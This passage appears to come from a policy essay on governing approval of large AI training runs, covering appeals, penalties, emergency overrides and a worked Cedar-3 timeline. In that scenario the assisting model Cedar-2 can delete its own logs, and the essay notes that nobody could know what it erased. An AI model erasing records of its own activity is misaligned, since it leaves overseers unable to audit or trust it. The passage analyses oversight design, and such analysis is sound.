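A developer that thinks a refusal is dishonest needs a way to appeal. A neutral panel could hear the case, but it is hard to decide how much the panel should defer to the approver. If it accepts any stated reason, as American courts have often done with the Federal Election Commission, the appeal is worthless. If it reviews the whole application from scratch, it becomes the real approver and the best target for capture.

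It would be better for the panel to decide only whether the refusal rested on a listed ground and some evidence. If it did not, the approver's alternate would review the application. The panel should never approve a run itself. Even this limited appeal would take a week or two, and a developer with plenty of lawyers would probably appeal every refusal.

Penalties for bad faith are hard to apply because they depend on motive. An auditor that fears a large fine for refusing may approve a doubtful run to avoid it, since nobody has proposed fining approvers for being too generous. A milder penalty would be to remove an approver after the panel had found several of its refusals baseless. A single proven demand for money, secrets or a favour should be enough for removal. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty.

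An emergency override would let someone, perhaps a head of government with a judge's agreement, allow a training run that the parties had not approved. Supporters might imagine a cyberattack that only a new model could stop. Such cases should be rare, since most emergencies would be over before a large run finished. Defenders would more likely use an existing model, which needs no vote on training.

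The override would also be the obvious way for a leader to get around the rule. If it exists at all, it should allow only a small amount of additional training on an existing model, expire within days, and require an immediate public announcement.

### One contested application

Suppose the developer of Cedar-3, the invented model used earlier, seeks approval under a 3-of-5 rule. The rival laboratory still has a vote. Three approvals permit the run and three refusals forbid it. If neither side has three votes by the 45-day deadline, the default outcome applies.

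On day 0 the developer submits a complete record. Its safety committee approves on day 3. On day 12 the rival refuses, saying the compute ceiling is too high, and one of its executives privately offers to reconsider in return for early access to Cedar-3. The regulator approves on day 20. On day 31 the auditor finds that Cedar-2, the model helping with the research, can delete its own logs, and asks for a fix. The international body never answers, because it has too few members to hold a meeting. On day 45 there are two approvals and one refusal.

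| Day | Default refusal | Default approval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | The run may not start. The developer appeals against the rival's refusal. | The run has permission to start. |
| 46 | The panel receives the executive's offer as evidence. | Training begins while Cedar-2 can still delete its logs. |
| 52 | The developer repairs the logs and sends the auditor a new test. | The developer repairs the logs. Nobody can be sure what Cedar-2 deleted in the past six days. |
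| 59 | The panel finds that the rival was bargaining and gives its seat to an alternate. | Training continues. |
| 60 | The auditor confirms the repair and casts the third approval. | The auditor confirms the repair. The run is about a quarter complete. |
| 61 | Training begins. | Training continues. |

Default refusal delays the start by 15 days. If the developer had already rented its 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $72 million, about a quarter of the chip bill for the whole run. The delay lets the developer start with logs that an auditor can trust, but the money would be wasted if the auditor's worry was mistaken.

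The appeal doesn't change the starting date, because the auditor casts the third vote, but it means that someone else will hold the rival's seat for the next application. Under default approval, the developer would have had no reason to appeal, and the rival would have kept its vote.

Neither default protects against an approver that approves too readily. If the international body had approved on day 40 without examining the logs, training could have begun on day 41 over the auditor's objection. The auditor could then have paused the run for 72 hours, but the developer needed 21 days to make the repair the auditor requested. The pause would have worked only because the run could not resume without a new set of approvals.

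Under unanimity and default refusal, the auditor's approval on day 60 would not be enough. The rival's alternate would have to review the application from the beginning, and the international body would need enough members to meet. If its member states could not agree whom to appoint, Cedar-3 might still be waiting a year later, even though nobody had found anything else wrong with it.
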